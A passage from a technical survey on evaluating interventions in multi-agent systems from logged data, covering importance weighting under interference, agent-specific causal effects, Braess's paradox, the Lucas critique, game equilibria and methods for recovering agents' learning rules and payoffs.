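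Suppose the old policy tossed a coin for each region and the new one treats every region. With $m$ regions, a record's weight is $2^m$ if all of them were treated and 0 otherwise, so with ten regions it is either 1,024 or 0. The average weight is 1 for any number of regions, but the variance is $2^m - 1$, which is 1 for a single region and 1,023 for ten.

In 100 days of data, the chance of at least one day with all ten regions treated is about 9%. The estimate is 0 if there is no such day, whatever happened in the regions, and about ten times that day's outcome if there is one. Neither estimate is useful, although the method is correct on average over many repetitions.

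### Weights that add up instead of multiplying

A milder assumption than a simple count still makes the problem manageable. Zhang and Imai (2025), in *Individualized Policy Evaluation and Learning under Clustered Network Interference*, consider agents in separate clusters, such as households or villages, who affect one another only within their cluster. They assume that the effects of the treatments add up:

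$$\mathbb{E}[Y_j(a)] = g_{j0} + \sum_{k=1}^{m} g_{jk}\,a_k$$

Here $a_k$ is 1 if agent $k$ receives the treatment, and $g_{jk}$ is the effect of that treatment on agent $j$. The effect can differ for every pair and depend on the characteristics of the whole cluster, so treating a close friend may have a larger effect than treating an acquaintance, and one person may influence another without being influenced in return. But the model rules out interactions between treatments, so the effect of treating one child cannot depend on whether the planner also treats a sibling.

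The lunch stalls fit this model, because stall A serves $50 + 20a_A - 16a_B$ customers. A planner who has no record of a day with two subsidies could still predict the result from days with one subsidy and days with none.

Under this assumption, the product of ratios can give way to a sum. If $e_j$ is the probability that the old policy gave agent $j$ the treatment that the new policy would choose, the weight of a cluster is

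$$w = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\frac{\mathbb{1}[a_j = \pi_{\text{new}}(x_j)]}{e_j} - 1\right)$$

When coin tosses decide the treatments of ten agents and the new policy treats everyone, this weight ranges from −9 to 11 and has a variance of 10 instead of 1,023. Every cluster contributes to the estimate, including those whose treatments do not match the new policy.

Even though some weights are negative, the estimate is correct on average when the model holds. If separate coin tosses decide each stall's subsidy, a day has weight −1 with no subsidy, 1 with one and 3 with two. The average number of customers per stall is 50, 52 and 54 on these days, and days with one subsidy are twice as common as either of the others. The estimate for subsidising both stalls therefore averages (−50 + 2 × 52 + 3 × 54) / 4 = 54, which is correct. If two subsidies instead made the square so popular that each stall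 served 70 customers, the treatments would interact, and the estimate would average 66, which is too low.

Zhang and Imai can allow for such interactions by adding terms for pairs or larger sets of agents, but this increases the variance. If they include every possible interaction, the estimator again becomes the one with multiplied weights. In their experience, adding up the agents' effects, with or without terms for pairs, is usually enough.

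Zhang and Imai use the estimates to search for a good rule for deciding whom to treat from individual and network characteristics. Their upper bound on the rule's regret grows in proportion to the size of the largest cluster, while the usual bound for multiplied weights grows exponentially. For clusters of ten with treatment assigned by coin toss, the factors are about 20 and 1,024. Both bounds shrink with the square root of the number of clusters, so the multiplied weights would need roughly 2,600 times as many clusters to reach the same bound. Rules learned with the additive weights also did better in simulations. They applied the method to a Colombian programme that pays families to keep their children in school.

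If the old treatment probabilities are unknown, a planner has to estimate them. Zhang and Imai then combine the weights with a model of the outcome, so that the resulting estimate converges on the truth if either the estimated probabilities or the outcome model is right. The larger restriction is that the method needs many separate clusters. Records from 1,000 villages meet this requirement, but a single market in which everybody competes with everybody else counts as only one cluster.

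### Learning how to summarise the neighbours

Regions on a map rarely form separate clusters, because each has neighbours that have neighbours of their own. A common approach, the mean-field method, describes a region's surroundings by the average characteristics and treatments of its neighbours. Averaging can discard important differences between those neighbours. For example, if one of two neighbouring districts has 10 idle drivers and no orders, and the other has 10 orders and no drivers, drivers will want to move. If each district has 5 drivers and 5 orders, nobody needs to move, but the average is still 5 drivers and 5 orders per district.

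Dai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Deepsets for Off-policy Evaluation under Spatial or Spatio-temporal Interferences*, learn what to average instead:

$$\hat Y_i = \psi\left(x_i,\ a_i,\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)}\phi(x_j, a_j)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of neighbours of region $i$, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are neural networks. $\phi$ can learn to compute each neighbour's mismatch between drivers and orders before averaging. The prediction is permutation-invariant: swapping two neighbours does not change it. A network of this kind can approximate any continuous permutation-invariant function. The relational model in OBOE uses the same technique when it sums learned messages.

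Dai and colleagues first tested the method on grids of 25 and 100 regions, with 100 days of data and treatments assigned by coin toss. The learned and fixed averages did about equally well when the effects on neighbours were linear. When a treatment's effect depended on the state of the region that received it, the learned average had a much smaller error. It kept this advantage when the neighbours' effects had alternating weights of −0.2 and −0.8, even though the order of the neighbours then matters, which violates the assumption of permutation invariance.

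For a more realistic test, the researchers built a simulator from five days of a ride-hailing company's records, with 85 hexagonal regions. In the simulated data, regions were assigned discounts by coin toss, while the new policies would subsidise the 10 to 30 regions with the greatest mismatch between drivers and orders. With 4, 7 or 14 simulated days of data, the learned average performed well in most settings. The fixed average was erratic, and its squared error exceeded 1,000 in one setting. Because the data failed a test of the Markov property, the researchers added the previous 4 or 8 measurements to the state.

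A summary of the neighbours' treatments also helps with importance weighting, because a record is usable when its summary is close to what the new policy would produce, even if the exact treatments differ. Suppose the new policy would treat a region and three particular neighbours out of six. If coin tosses decided the past treatments, that exact pattern occurs on average on one day in 128. If only the number of treated neighbours matters, an average of 20 days in 128 are usable.

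Because the networks are flexible, they can need a lot of data. Dai and colleagues prove that permutation invariance does not improve the worst-case rate at which the error falls as data grows, although it reduced the variance in their experiments. With six neighbours, two recorded features per region and an outcome function with two bounded derivatives, halving the squared error at this rate takes about 76 times as much data. The experiments also assigned interventions by coin toss, so no hidden factor could influence both the intervention and the outcome. A real company's data can have such a factor, for example when staff step in during a storm or a large event that the logs do not mention.

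### Choosing policies for a simulated market

A planner cannot tell from average effects whether a policy was needed in a given case, since the group might have done just as well without it. *Invariant Causal Routing for Governing Social Norms in Online Market Economies* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) selects policies by how often they turn failure into success. The simulated market has a platform that sets subsidies, fees and exposure rules, and users with low, medium or high resources. The researchers calibrated the users' finances with a 2022 survey of American households. A social norm counts as reached when a long-run average stays within a chosen band. One norm is that users with few resources earn a higher return on investment than established users.

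If $Y(\theta)$ is 1 when the group reaches the norm under policy $\theta$ and 0 when it does not, and $\theta_0$ is the policy it would replace, the criterion is

$$\text{PNS} = P\big(Y(\theta) = 1 \text{ and } Y(\theta_0) = 0\big)$$

PNS stands for "probability of necessity and sufficiency". To estimate it, the researchers run the market under both the old and new policies with the same random numbers and count the pairs of runs in which only the new policy succeeds. In 96.6% of pairs, switching from a fixed baseline to a policy aimed at fair exposure brought all groups to the norm just described.

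The method then builds a list of rules, each assigning a policy to certain starting conditions. It adds the most useful rule first and, at the end, removes rules that contribute little. Yu and colleagues compared these lists with lists that ranked policies by correlation or by how often the norm held under each policy.

| How the rules were chosen | Rules | Success only with the new policy | Success with the new policy |
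|---|---|---|---|
| PNS | 24 | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| PNS, after removing weak rules | 12 | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| Correlation | 46 | 74.1% | 93.1% |
| Correlation, after removing weak rules | 18 | 67.7% | 79.6% |
| Frequency of success | 48 | 56.5% | 91.5% |
| At random | 60 | 25.1% | 35.4% |

The lists chosen by PNS are shorter and, as expected, score much higher on PNS. The full correlation list has nearly as high a success rate, but many of its successes would also have happened under the old policy. This matters more if changing policy takes a lot of resources than if the planner only wants the group to reach the norm.

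A planner who has only logs cannot follow this procedure, because each recorded episode used only one policy. Suppose a randomised trial shows 60% success under the new policy and 40% under the old. The PNS is 20% if the new policy never fails where the old one would succeed, and 60% if the new policy succeeds only where the old one would fail. The trial is compatible with both values. The test runs also used the same equations as the training runs, with new random numbers, so they are weak evidence about markets that work differently.

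### Effects that pass through other agents

A planner who knows the total effect of an action may still want to know how much of that effect came from the other agents' responses. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that suggests treatments for patients with sepsis, supervised by a clinician who can override it. Suppose the system suggested treatment C and the patient died. If it had suggested treatment E, the patient might have lived, but perhaps only because the clinician would have overridden E with a better treatment.

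One way to isolate the part of an effect that passes through another agent is to compare three versions of the same episode. Suppose stall A could get a subsidy on Monday, and stall B could respond by cutting its prices on Tuesday.

| Version of the episode | B's prices on Tuesday | A's customers on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| A gets the subsidy | Cut | 60 |
| A gets no subsidy | Normal | 50 |
| A gets no subsidy, but B acts as if A had | Cut | 40 |

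The total effect of the subsidy on A's Tuesday trade is 60 − 50 = 10 customers. The effect through B is 40 − 50 = −10, so B's response worked against the subsidy. In general, the agent-specific effect is the change in the probability of the outcome when the original action stays in place, the chosen agents take the later actions they would have taken after the alternative action, and everyone else acts as in the original episode.

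An older tool, the path-specific effect, can miss responses of this kind because it blocks some of the arrows in the causal diagram. Suppose the clinician looks only at the patient's condition when deciding whether to take over. Treatment E would change that condition, which would change what the clinician does next. But to measure only the part of E's effect that passes through the clinician, the path-specific analysis blocks E's direct influence on the patient. The condition then never changes, so the measured effect is zero.

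In general, logs are not enough to identify agent-specific effects, and even a trial may not be enough to identify them for one particular episode. Suppose treatments C and E each save half of all patients. If they save the same half, E would not have helped anyone who died after C, but if they save opposite halves, E would have saved all of them. A trial that gives each patient one treatment would produce the same survival rates in both cases.

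Triantafyllou and colleagues choose between such possibilities by assuming what they call noise monotonicity. Roughly, chance in each part of the process must work like a single scale of luck, so that if two patients get the same treatment, whichever it is, the luckier one never does worse. In the example, the two treatments then save the same half of the patients. They also assume that the chance influences on different variables are independent, which excludes hidden common causes. Together, these assumptions identify the effect for a recorded episode.

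They also prove that noise monotonicity does not restrict which distributions a model can produce. The assumption therefore does not worsen a model's fit, but a planner also cannot use its logs to refute it. The planner has to judge from other knowledge whether some patients might respond well to C and badly to E while others do the reverse. In experiments that included a simulation of sepsis care, much of an action's effect often came from the behaviour of other agents, and the analysis gave useful results even where the assumptions did not hold.

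## Agents that change their behaviour in response

The assumption of fixed policies allows agents to react to new situations, but not to change the rule by which they react. For example, a clinician may be following the same rule when overriding one treatment suggested by an AI system and accepting another. A planner with good logs can learn that rule and predict the clinician's responses. If the clinician loses trust in the system and starts overriding it more often, the rule has changed, and the logs become a poor guide to future responses.

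Let $\pi_0$ be the policies the agents followed in the logs, and $\pi_a$ the policies they would settle on after living with the planner's change $a$. Let $M(a,\pi)$ be the value of the social metric when the planner has made change $a$ and the agents follow $\pi$, with $a = 0$ for no change. The full effect of the change then has two parts:

$$M(a,\pi_a) - M(0,\pi_0) = \big[M(a,\pi_0) - M(0,\pi_0)\big] + \big[M(a,\pi_a) - M(a,\pi_0)\big]$$

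The first bracket is the effect with fixed policies, and the second is the further effect of agents relearning. OBOE estimates only the first. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the method does not address how learning agents might change their policies in response to the planner.

Their experiments also measured only the first part, because the players had finished training. The 44.4 extra apples from removing a wall are therefore a gain within a single episode. If the players trained for thousands more episodes in which a planner removed a wall at step 30, they might stop relying on walls to guard their apples, or pick more before the wall came down. The experiments do not show how much of the gain would remain after this extra training.

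The effect with fixed policies may be all that matters for an evacuation that people go through once, but when a road that people use every day is changed, that effect may last only until they adapt.

### A new road that slows everyone down

The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road can make every driver's trip longer. In a common version of his example, 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same finish each morning, through either town A or town B.

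| Stretch | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Start to A | number of cars / 100 |
| A to finish | 45 |
| Start to B | 45 |
| B to finish | number of cars / 100 |

The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The planner then opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross.

If the drivers' policies stay fixed, nobody uses the link and trips still take 65 minutes. But the first driver to go from the start to A, across the link and on from B needs only 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes. Other drivers have the same reason to switch, and each one who does adds traffic to both stretches that can become congested. Once all 4,000 use the link, the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody can save time by going back to an old route, because that would now take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

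In the formula above, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 15 minutes. A planner that assumed fixed policies would expect the link to be harmless. More recordings of traffic without the link would not correct this error, because they would only show that drivers used to split evenly.

### The premise that Lucas attacked

Economists have known a general form of this problem since Robert Lucas published *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* in 1976. Governments at the time tested policies on statistical models of the form

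$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ is the policy, such as a tax rate, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock. Economists estimated the parameters $\theta$ from past data. To evaluate a new policy, they changed $x_t$ in the model and kept $F$ and $\theta$ fixed.

Lucas disputed the premise that $\theta$ stays the same under the new policy. The numbers in $\theta$ summarise how people decide to spend, invest and hire, and those decisions depend partly on the policy they expect. For example, an investment tax credit can have a different effect if firms expect the government to withdraw it soon than if they expect it to last. When the government changes the rule by which it sets $x_t$, people's expectations change, and so does $\theta$.

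A forward return predictor's estimates depend on the policies that produced the logs, so they could be wrong once the agents adapt, even if the predictor had a complete record of the state and millions of similar cases. The critique is therefore separate from the problems of hidden common causes and lack of overlap. It does not apply to forecasts made while the policy stays the same, but a model can be good at those and still be useless for comparing policies.

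Lucas's argument does not determine the size of the error, which is zero in the OBOE experiments because the players cannot learn. When agents do learn, the critique implies that a planner should look for something more stable than their habits, such as their rewards and learning rule.

### Whether agents know of the change before they choose

Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made before agents choose their policies from those made after, and this timing determines the order of the planner's calculation. If the agents know of the change in advance, the planner changes the game and then works out what they will do; otherwise, the planner works out what they do in the original game and then makes the change.

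Their example is a job market in which half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A firm's automated hiring system has data on whether applicants went to university, but not on whether they work hard. A worker gains 5 by getting a job. Hard workers lose 1 by going to university, and lazy workers lose 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

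This game has several Nash equilibria, meaning combinations of policies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own policy. In one, the firm hires all graduates but no more than 60% of other applicants, so every worker goes to university. Workers then get 3.5 on average, which is 5 minus an average cost of 1.5.

Suppose that a planner replaces the workers' choice with a lottery that sends a random half of them to university.

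| | Applicants without a degree who get a job | Average payoff to a worker |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lottery | At most 60% (there are none) | 3.5 |
| Lottery, firm does not know | At most 60% | 1.75 to 3.25 |
| Lottery, firm knows | All | 4.25 |

The last payoff is from Hammond and colleagues, and the range above it follows from the same assumptions. If the firm knows about the lottery, it has no reason to prefer graduates. It gains 0.5 on average by hiring a random applicant and loses 0.5 by rejecting one, so it hires everybody. A planner that assumed fixed policies would conclude that the lottery harms workers, but workers are better off once the firm adapts.

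Even if the policies were fixed, the logs would not determine the effect. Everyone in the logs went to university, so they contain no record of how the firm treats applicants without a degree. The table therefore gives a range.

Multiple equilibria make predictions even less certain. Hammond and colleagues also consider forcing a worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge. The worker's payoff is then −1.5 in some equilibria and 3.5 in others, because in some equilibria no worker chooses to go to university and the firm might reject anyone who did. Their method therefore returns a set of answers, which a planner can use to check whether a change helps in every equilibrium or only in some.

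The method also identifies which parts of a game matter to each agent's choice. The firm's best policy depends on its own payoffs, the share of hard workers and the workers' policy. Given the workers' policy, their payoffs do not affect this choice. A subsidy for students would therefore affect hiring only if it changed who goes to university.

To use this method, the planner must know the game and make an assumption about how agents choose, for instance that each plays a best response to the others. Hammond and colleagues also assume that the agents know the game, but they do not require perfect rationality. The method can represent agents who keep a strategy when switching would gain them at most a small amount.

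Often only some agents know about an intervention. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* handles this by breaking any intervention into four basic operations: fixing a variable, changing the mechanism that determines it, adding a variable and removing one. Each agent then adapts only to the operations it can see.

Suppose only 500 drivers in the road example, half from each route, find out about the link. Their trips take 45 minutes and the other drivers' trips take 67.5, so the average falls slightly, from 65 to 64.7. If 1,000 drivers know, the average is back at 65, and it climbs to 80 as the rest find out. A trial with 500 drivers would therefore show a small improvement, even though the link makes everyone worse off once all drivers know about it.

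### Changing one agent and relying on the others to adapt

Adaptation can also turn a small change into a large benefit. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) guide a single agent and rely on the rest of the group to adjust. Their example is two companies, A and B, that share a warehouse. Each can organise its stock to save space or to move items quickly. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

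| | B saves space | B goes for speed |
|---|---|---|
| A saves space | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| A goes for speed | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

If both companies go for speed, a company that switches alone lowers its payoff from 5 to 3. If the planner then persuades A to save space, the change seems harmful only if B's policy is held fixed, in which case the total payoff falls from 10 to 9. B can raise its own payoff from 6 to 9 by saving space too, which brings the total to 18. A then has no reason to switch back, since that would lower its payoff from 9 to 6.

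To analyse larger games, Liu and colleagues draw a multi-agent influence diagram, which has a node for each chance event, decision and payoff, and arrows that represent influence and information. From this they derive a second graph of the decisions. An arrow runs from one decision to another if an agent must know the policy behind the first to choose well at the second. In the warehouse, the arrows run both ways. When decisions depend on each other like this, agents that learn independently may fail to settle, because each is adapting to others that are still changing. Liu and colleagues argue that guiding one agent can remove this mutual dependence and make the game easier for the others to learn.

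The guided agent gets an additional goal that does not conflict with the team's, and an extra reward for pursuing it. An extra network, the "pre-policy", takes in the agent's observations and a measure of its progress towards that goal. The network's output feeds into the part of the agent that estimates how good its actions are. The other agents learn from the ordinary team reward.

The researchers tested the method in two environments, with five random seeds each. In the first, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding, and the guided agent earned extra reward for approaching one particular landmark. The second was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints. The guided player had to learn a convention that human players use, such as warning teammates who hold a five, because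 the deck has only one five of each colour.

In the landmark game, independent learners with one guided agent did about as well as agents trained by a method that combines their value estimates during training. In two-player Hanabi, the guided player learned the convention, and independent learners with one guided player matched or beat unguided teams trained by centralised methods. Guiding both players led to similar scores, but they followed the convention less closely on average than a single guided player did. In four-player Hanabi, teams with one guided player scored higher than both unguided teams and teams in which every player was guided. When the guided agent had the extra reward but not the extra network, it still pursued its additional goal, but the team did less well at the main task.

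In another experiment with landmarks, one agent moved five times as fast as the other two. Guiding a slow agent helped the team slightly more than guiding the fast one, perhaps because the two slow agents had the most trouble coordinating with each other. So the most capable agent is not always the best one to guide.

Some of these gains may come from the convention, because the rival methods did not have this human knowledge. The theory also offers little reassurance, because Liu and colleagues prove only that there is some intervention that does not make the desired outcome less likely, and doing nothing already satisfies this.

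The method also needs more than logs. The agents learn together in a simulator, for two million steps in the landmark game, and the researchers have to know the influence diagram in advance. Because the agents share a team reward, the others benefit from adapting to the guided agent. In a social dilemma such as Cleanup, the others might instead clean less when one player cleans more.

### What the logs must contain

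To predict which policies agents will settle on, a planner needs to know which combinations of policies are stable. A combination is stable only if no agent would gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs, so the planner needs data on the payoffs from such changes.

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, made this requirement precise for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let $\mu^*$ and $\nu^*$ be the two players' policies in an equilibrium. The logs satisfy unilateral concentration if they cover every situation that can arise under

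$$(\mu^*, \nu)\ \text{for any}\ \nu \qquad \text{and} \qquad (\mu, \nu^*)\ \text{for any}\ \mu$$

In other words, they must show what happens when either player does anything at all while the other keeps to the equilibrium policy.

Cui and Du use a small game to show that a single gap can make the problem unsolvable. Player 1 chooses a row and wants a high number, while player 2 chooses a column and wants a low one.

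| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Row 2 | not in the logs | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is row 1 and column 1 if the missing number is 0, and row 2 and column 2 if it is 1. The logs contain both combinations, but which one is stable depends on a deviation that is missing from the logs, so more data of the same kind would not help. Whatever policies a method proposes, the players' possible gains from deviating add up to at least 0.25 in one of the two games.

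This requirement is stricter than the single-agent one, where pessimism works if the logs cover just one good policy. In a game, logs that cover only the equilibrium are not enough to verify that it is an equilibrium.

Unilateral concentration is also sufficient in these games. Cui and Du give a pessimistic algorithm for which the players' combined gain from deviating is, leaving out logarithmic factors, at most about

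$$\sqrt{\frac{C^* S A B H^3}{n}}$$

after $n$ episodes of $H$ steps, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions. $C^*$ measures how rare the necessary deviations are in the logs. In the small game, it would be 4 if all four combinations were equally common, and 100 if the missing one made up 1% of the records. The planner would then need 25 times as many episodes for the same guarantee.

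The logs only have to contain one equilibrium and every departure from it by a single player. For five players with four actions each, that is 16 of the 1,024 joint actions. Agents that are still learning produce records of these departures, because each occasionally tries a random action while the others mostly follow their policies. Logs of finished agents that no longer explore may contain no such departures.

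A planner, however, needs to know the equilibrium of the changed game. If the intervention is a subsidy, the planner can add the payments to the recorded rewards and reuse the logs, as long as the logs cover deviations from the new equilibrium. If the intervention is a new road, the logs contain no trips on it. We could work out the 40-minute trip in the Braess example only because we knew how travel time depends on traffic.

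Cui and Du's guarantee also benefits from the fact that all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value. In the warehouse, one equilibrium is worth 18 in total and the other 10. Even with complete data on deviations, the planner would learn only that both are stable, not which one the companies will reach.

### How far past behaviour limits the next choice

An agent may also behave differently without further training, because it can work out what a change implies. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can predict such an agent. They assume the agent has an internal model that correctly predicts the results of its decisions in a familiar environment, and that it makes the decision with the best expected result under that model. The observer has data on the results of each decision in that environment but cannot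 inspect the model.

In one example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A blood pressure indicator $Z$ is 1 for 40% of patients. Treatment 1 helps all of these patients, and treatment 0 helps half of them. The system must then treat people who also take a second drug, which sets $Z$ to 1 for everyone.

The 40% of patients who would have had $Z = 1$ anyway contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the advantage of treatment 1. The other 60% never had $Z = 1$ in the data, so their contribution under the system's model could be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6. The total therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and the observer cannot rule out either choice.

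In general, if $P_d$ is the distribution of the data under treatment $d$, and $Y = 1$ means that the treatment helped, the smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 is

$$P_1(Z=1, Y=1) + P_0(Z=1, Y=0) - 1$$

This comes to 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 in the example. The result would be positive if more than two thirds of patients had $Z = 1$, and treatment 1 still helped all of those patients and treatment 0 half of them. The observer could then be sure that the system would not choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are exact. When the condition for ruling out a decision fails, there are two internal models that fit all the data but lead to opposite choices.

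Data from additional environments can narrow the range, while weaker assumptions about the agent widen it. The table shows the results for the same two treatments.

| What the observer assumes | Advantage of treatment 1 |
|---|---|
| The internal model is correct in the familiar environment | −0.40 to 0.80 |
| Its probabilities may be off by a total variation distance of 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The system pursues a goal that is met at least 90% of the time when the treatment helps | −0.64 to 0.82 |
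| The system knows that blood pressure has changed, but not how | −1 to 1 |

The last row holds for any data. If nothing is specified about how the agents' behaviour changes, past behaviour does not rule out any decision.

Bellot and colleagues consider only one agent. In a group, each agent also faces changes in the others' behaviour, which neither it nor the planner can usually specify in advance. A planner that uses only past behaviour is therefore probably closer to the last row than to the first. To do better, it needs assumptions about how the agents reason or learn, or evidence of how they responded to earlier changes.

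### A planner tested on people

These limits concern what can be guaranteed, and behaviour may be more stable in practice. Some evidence comes from the resource-allocation planner in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster et al., *Nature Communications*, 2025). The players repeatedly receive shares of a common pool and decide how much to give back. Whatever they return grows, so the pool lasts only if they give back enough.

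The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, trained the planner by trial and error on these simulated players, and then let it allocate resources to real people. The planner learned to be more generous when the pool was fuller, and to give less for a while to players who kept too much. With real people, it outperformed the simpler rules, producing a large surplus and sharing it more equally.

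The imitations were still good enough under a new rule for the planner to beat the alternatives. One likely reason is that they captured how people respond to what they receive, as well as how much they usually give. A planner that cuts a player's share can predict the reaction without assuming that the player's way of responding has changed.

The result does not show that people's policies stayed the same, because a planner can choose well even if its predictions are somewhat off, as OBOE did. A direct test of stability would compare what simulated and real players gave back under the planner's rule, round by round. An experimental session also gives people little time to look for weaknesses in the rule. Over months, they might learn how much they can keep before the planner cuts their share, and how soon it restores it.

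## Recovering how agents learn and what pays them

To predict how people will adapt to its rule over months, a planner needs to know their payoffs (what they would gain by changing their behaviour) and their learning rule (how they respond to such gains). Two recent methods, SIAR and DIML, use records of agents that are still learning to recover one of these when the other is known. SIAR recovers the learning rule, and DIML recovers the payoffs.

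### Why settled behaviour reveals so little

Suppose a commuter drives to work every day and never takes the bus. Driving must be at least as good for the commuter as the bus, but it could be better by 1 euro or by 20. A bus subsidy of 5 euros would change the commuter's behaviour in the first case but not in the second. Records of another thousand car trips would not help the planner tell which case it faces.

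Imperfect choices are more informative. As *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) points out, an agent that sometimes picks worse actions lets an observer estimate the value of actions that a perfect optimiser would never take. If the commuter sometimes takes the bus, and does so more often when driving has less of an advantage, the observer can estimate that advantage from the share of bus trips.

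Even so, settled behaviour reveals only an agent's average gain from an action, given what the other agents usually do. Suppose two fishers each choose between a north lake and a south lake every morning. Once they have settled, fisher 2 goes north on half of all days, and the planner works out from fisher 1's choices that going north gains fisher 1 one extra fish on average. Fisher 1 might gain 2 fish when fisher 2 is in the south and 0 when fisher 2 is in the north, but the average also fits a gain of 1 in both cases, or a gain of 4 and a loss of 2. If the planner closes the north lake to fisher 2, these possibilities predict that fisher 1 will gain 2, 1 or 4 fish, respectively, by going north.

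Records from when the fishers were still learning can settle the question. Suppose fisher 2 went north on 80% of days back then, and fisher 1's average gain from going north was 0.4. Then fisher 1 must gain 2 from going north when fisher 2 is in the south and 0 when fisher 2 is in the north, because only these values fit both averages: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 and 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4.

### A learning rule from five observations

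In Sakos, Varvitsiotis and Piliouras (2023), in *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, the planner knows the payoffs and can watch the agents only briefly before it has to act. The method is called SIAR, for Side-Information Assisted Regression. It describes each agent by its mixed strategy $x_i$, a list of the probabilities with which it takes each action. Learning moves these probabilities, and the unknown function $f$ gives the direction and speed of the movement for every combination of strategies:

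$$\dot x = f(x)$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the agents' strategies at about five moments, and estimate how fast each probability is changing at those moments.
2. Approximate $f$ by a polynomial $p$ of a chosen degree.
3. Among the polynomials that satisfy certain constraints, find the one that best fits the observed speeds, by minimising $\sum_i\sum_k \lVert p_i(x(t_k)) - \dot x_i(t_k)\rVert^2$.
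4. Run the fitted equation forward from any starting point to predict where the agents will go.

Five observations would normally be far too few. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins otherwise. Let $x$ and $y$ be their probabilities of showing heads. A degree-3 polynomial in $x$ and $y$ has ten coefficients for each player, but five observations give only five equations for them, so infinitely many polynomials fit the data exactly.

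The constraints make up for the missing data. One requires each player's probabilities to add up to 1 and never fall below 0. In matching pennies, $x$ therefore cannot decrease at $x = 0$ or increase at $x = 1$. Without this constraint, a fitted equation could predict that a player will show heads with a probability of −0.2.

The other constraint, positive correlation, requires that agents tend towards what pays them more. If $v_i(x)$ lists what each of agent $i$'s actions would earn against the others' current strategies, then

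$$\langle f_i(x), v_i(x)\rangle > 0$$

whenever the strategies are changing. In matching pennies, this means that player 1 shows heads more often over time while $y$ is above one half, and less often while $y$ is below it. The constraint supplies the agents' motives, which a method designed for pendulums or fluids would leave out.

In this game, the two constraints together almost determine the answer. Player 1's movement changes direction at $y = 1/2$, so the polynomial must be zero there. At $x = 0$ with $y$ below one half, one constraint forbids $x$ to fall and the other forbids it to rise, so it cannot move at all. A polynomial that is zero along half of an edge is zero along the whole edge, and the same reasoning applies at $x = 1$. The only polynomials of degree 3 that meet all these conditions are

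$$p_1(x,y) = c\,x(1-x)(2y-1)$$

with a single unknown number $c$, which five observations easily determine. Positive correlation alone would have left six unknown coefficients, one more than the number of observations.

Sakos and colleagues tested SIAR on players that follow the replicator dynamics, a rule by which an action becomes more frequent in proportion to how much its payoff exceeds the player's average. The players initially chose heads with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.125. From five observations between times 0 and 0.8, SIAR predicted their behaviour up to time 10 almost perfectly. SINDy, a standard method that looks for equations with few terms, was accurate only near the observations. With noise added to the data, each constraint improved accuracy, and using both made the predictions nearly perfect.

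The replicator dynamics in this game are a polynomial of degree 3, with $c = 2$, so the method could find the exact rule. A harder test used congestion games, in which 2 to 10 players choose between two roads. With ten players there are 252 equilibria, one for each way of splitting them evenly between the roads, and the planner wants to know which one they will reach. The researchers fitted SIAR to 100 short runs, again with five observations each, and tested every fit on 1,000 new starting points. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 0.01 of where the players ended up. Average accuracy was at least 96.1%, and it was 100% with polynomials of degree 5, even for learning rules that are not polynomials.

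For these games, the researchers also assumed that all players learn in the same way. One of the learning rules, a smooth form of Q-learning, includes exploration, so players may move towards an action with a lower reward. The researchers adjusted the positive-correlation constraint to allow for this and searched for the exploration rate that best fitted the data.

They also tried a version of rock-paper-scissors in which ties slightly favour one player. This makes learning chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially. The prediction stayed within 0.01 of the true path for at least eight Lyapunov times, during which a tiny initial error typically grows about 3,000-fold.

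These agents were all simulated, and their strategies were visible as probabilities, but ordinary logs contain only actions. To estimate a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.01, a planner needs about 2,500 choices, all made before the agent learns much more. A log of five players would not supply that many in time, though traffic counts from a city with thousands of similar drivers might.

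The planner must also know the payoffs. Sakos and colleagues suggest asking the agents once in advance, which may be feasible for commuters but less so for firms that keep their costs secret. A fitted polynomial describes learning under the payoffs in force during the recording, so a planner that wants to change those payoffs needs an extended version of SIAR that takes incentives as an input.

### Payoffs from the actions of learners

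On many platforms, nobody outside the company knows the rule that determines who gets paid what. In *DIML* (Differentiable Inverse Mechanism Learning), An and Du (2026) try to reconstruct such a rule from the logged actions of agents that are learning under it. The logs need not contain payoffs. They call the rule a mechanism, a function $M_\theta$ that maps the actions of all agents to a payoff for each agent. This function can be a neural network with parameters $\theta$.

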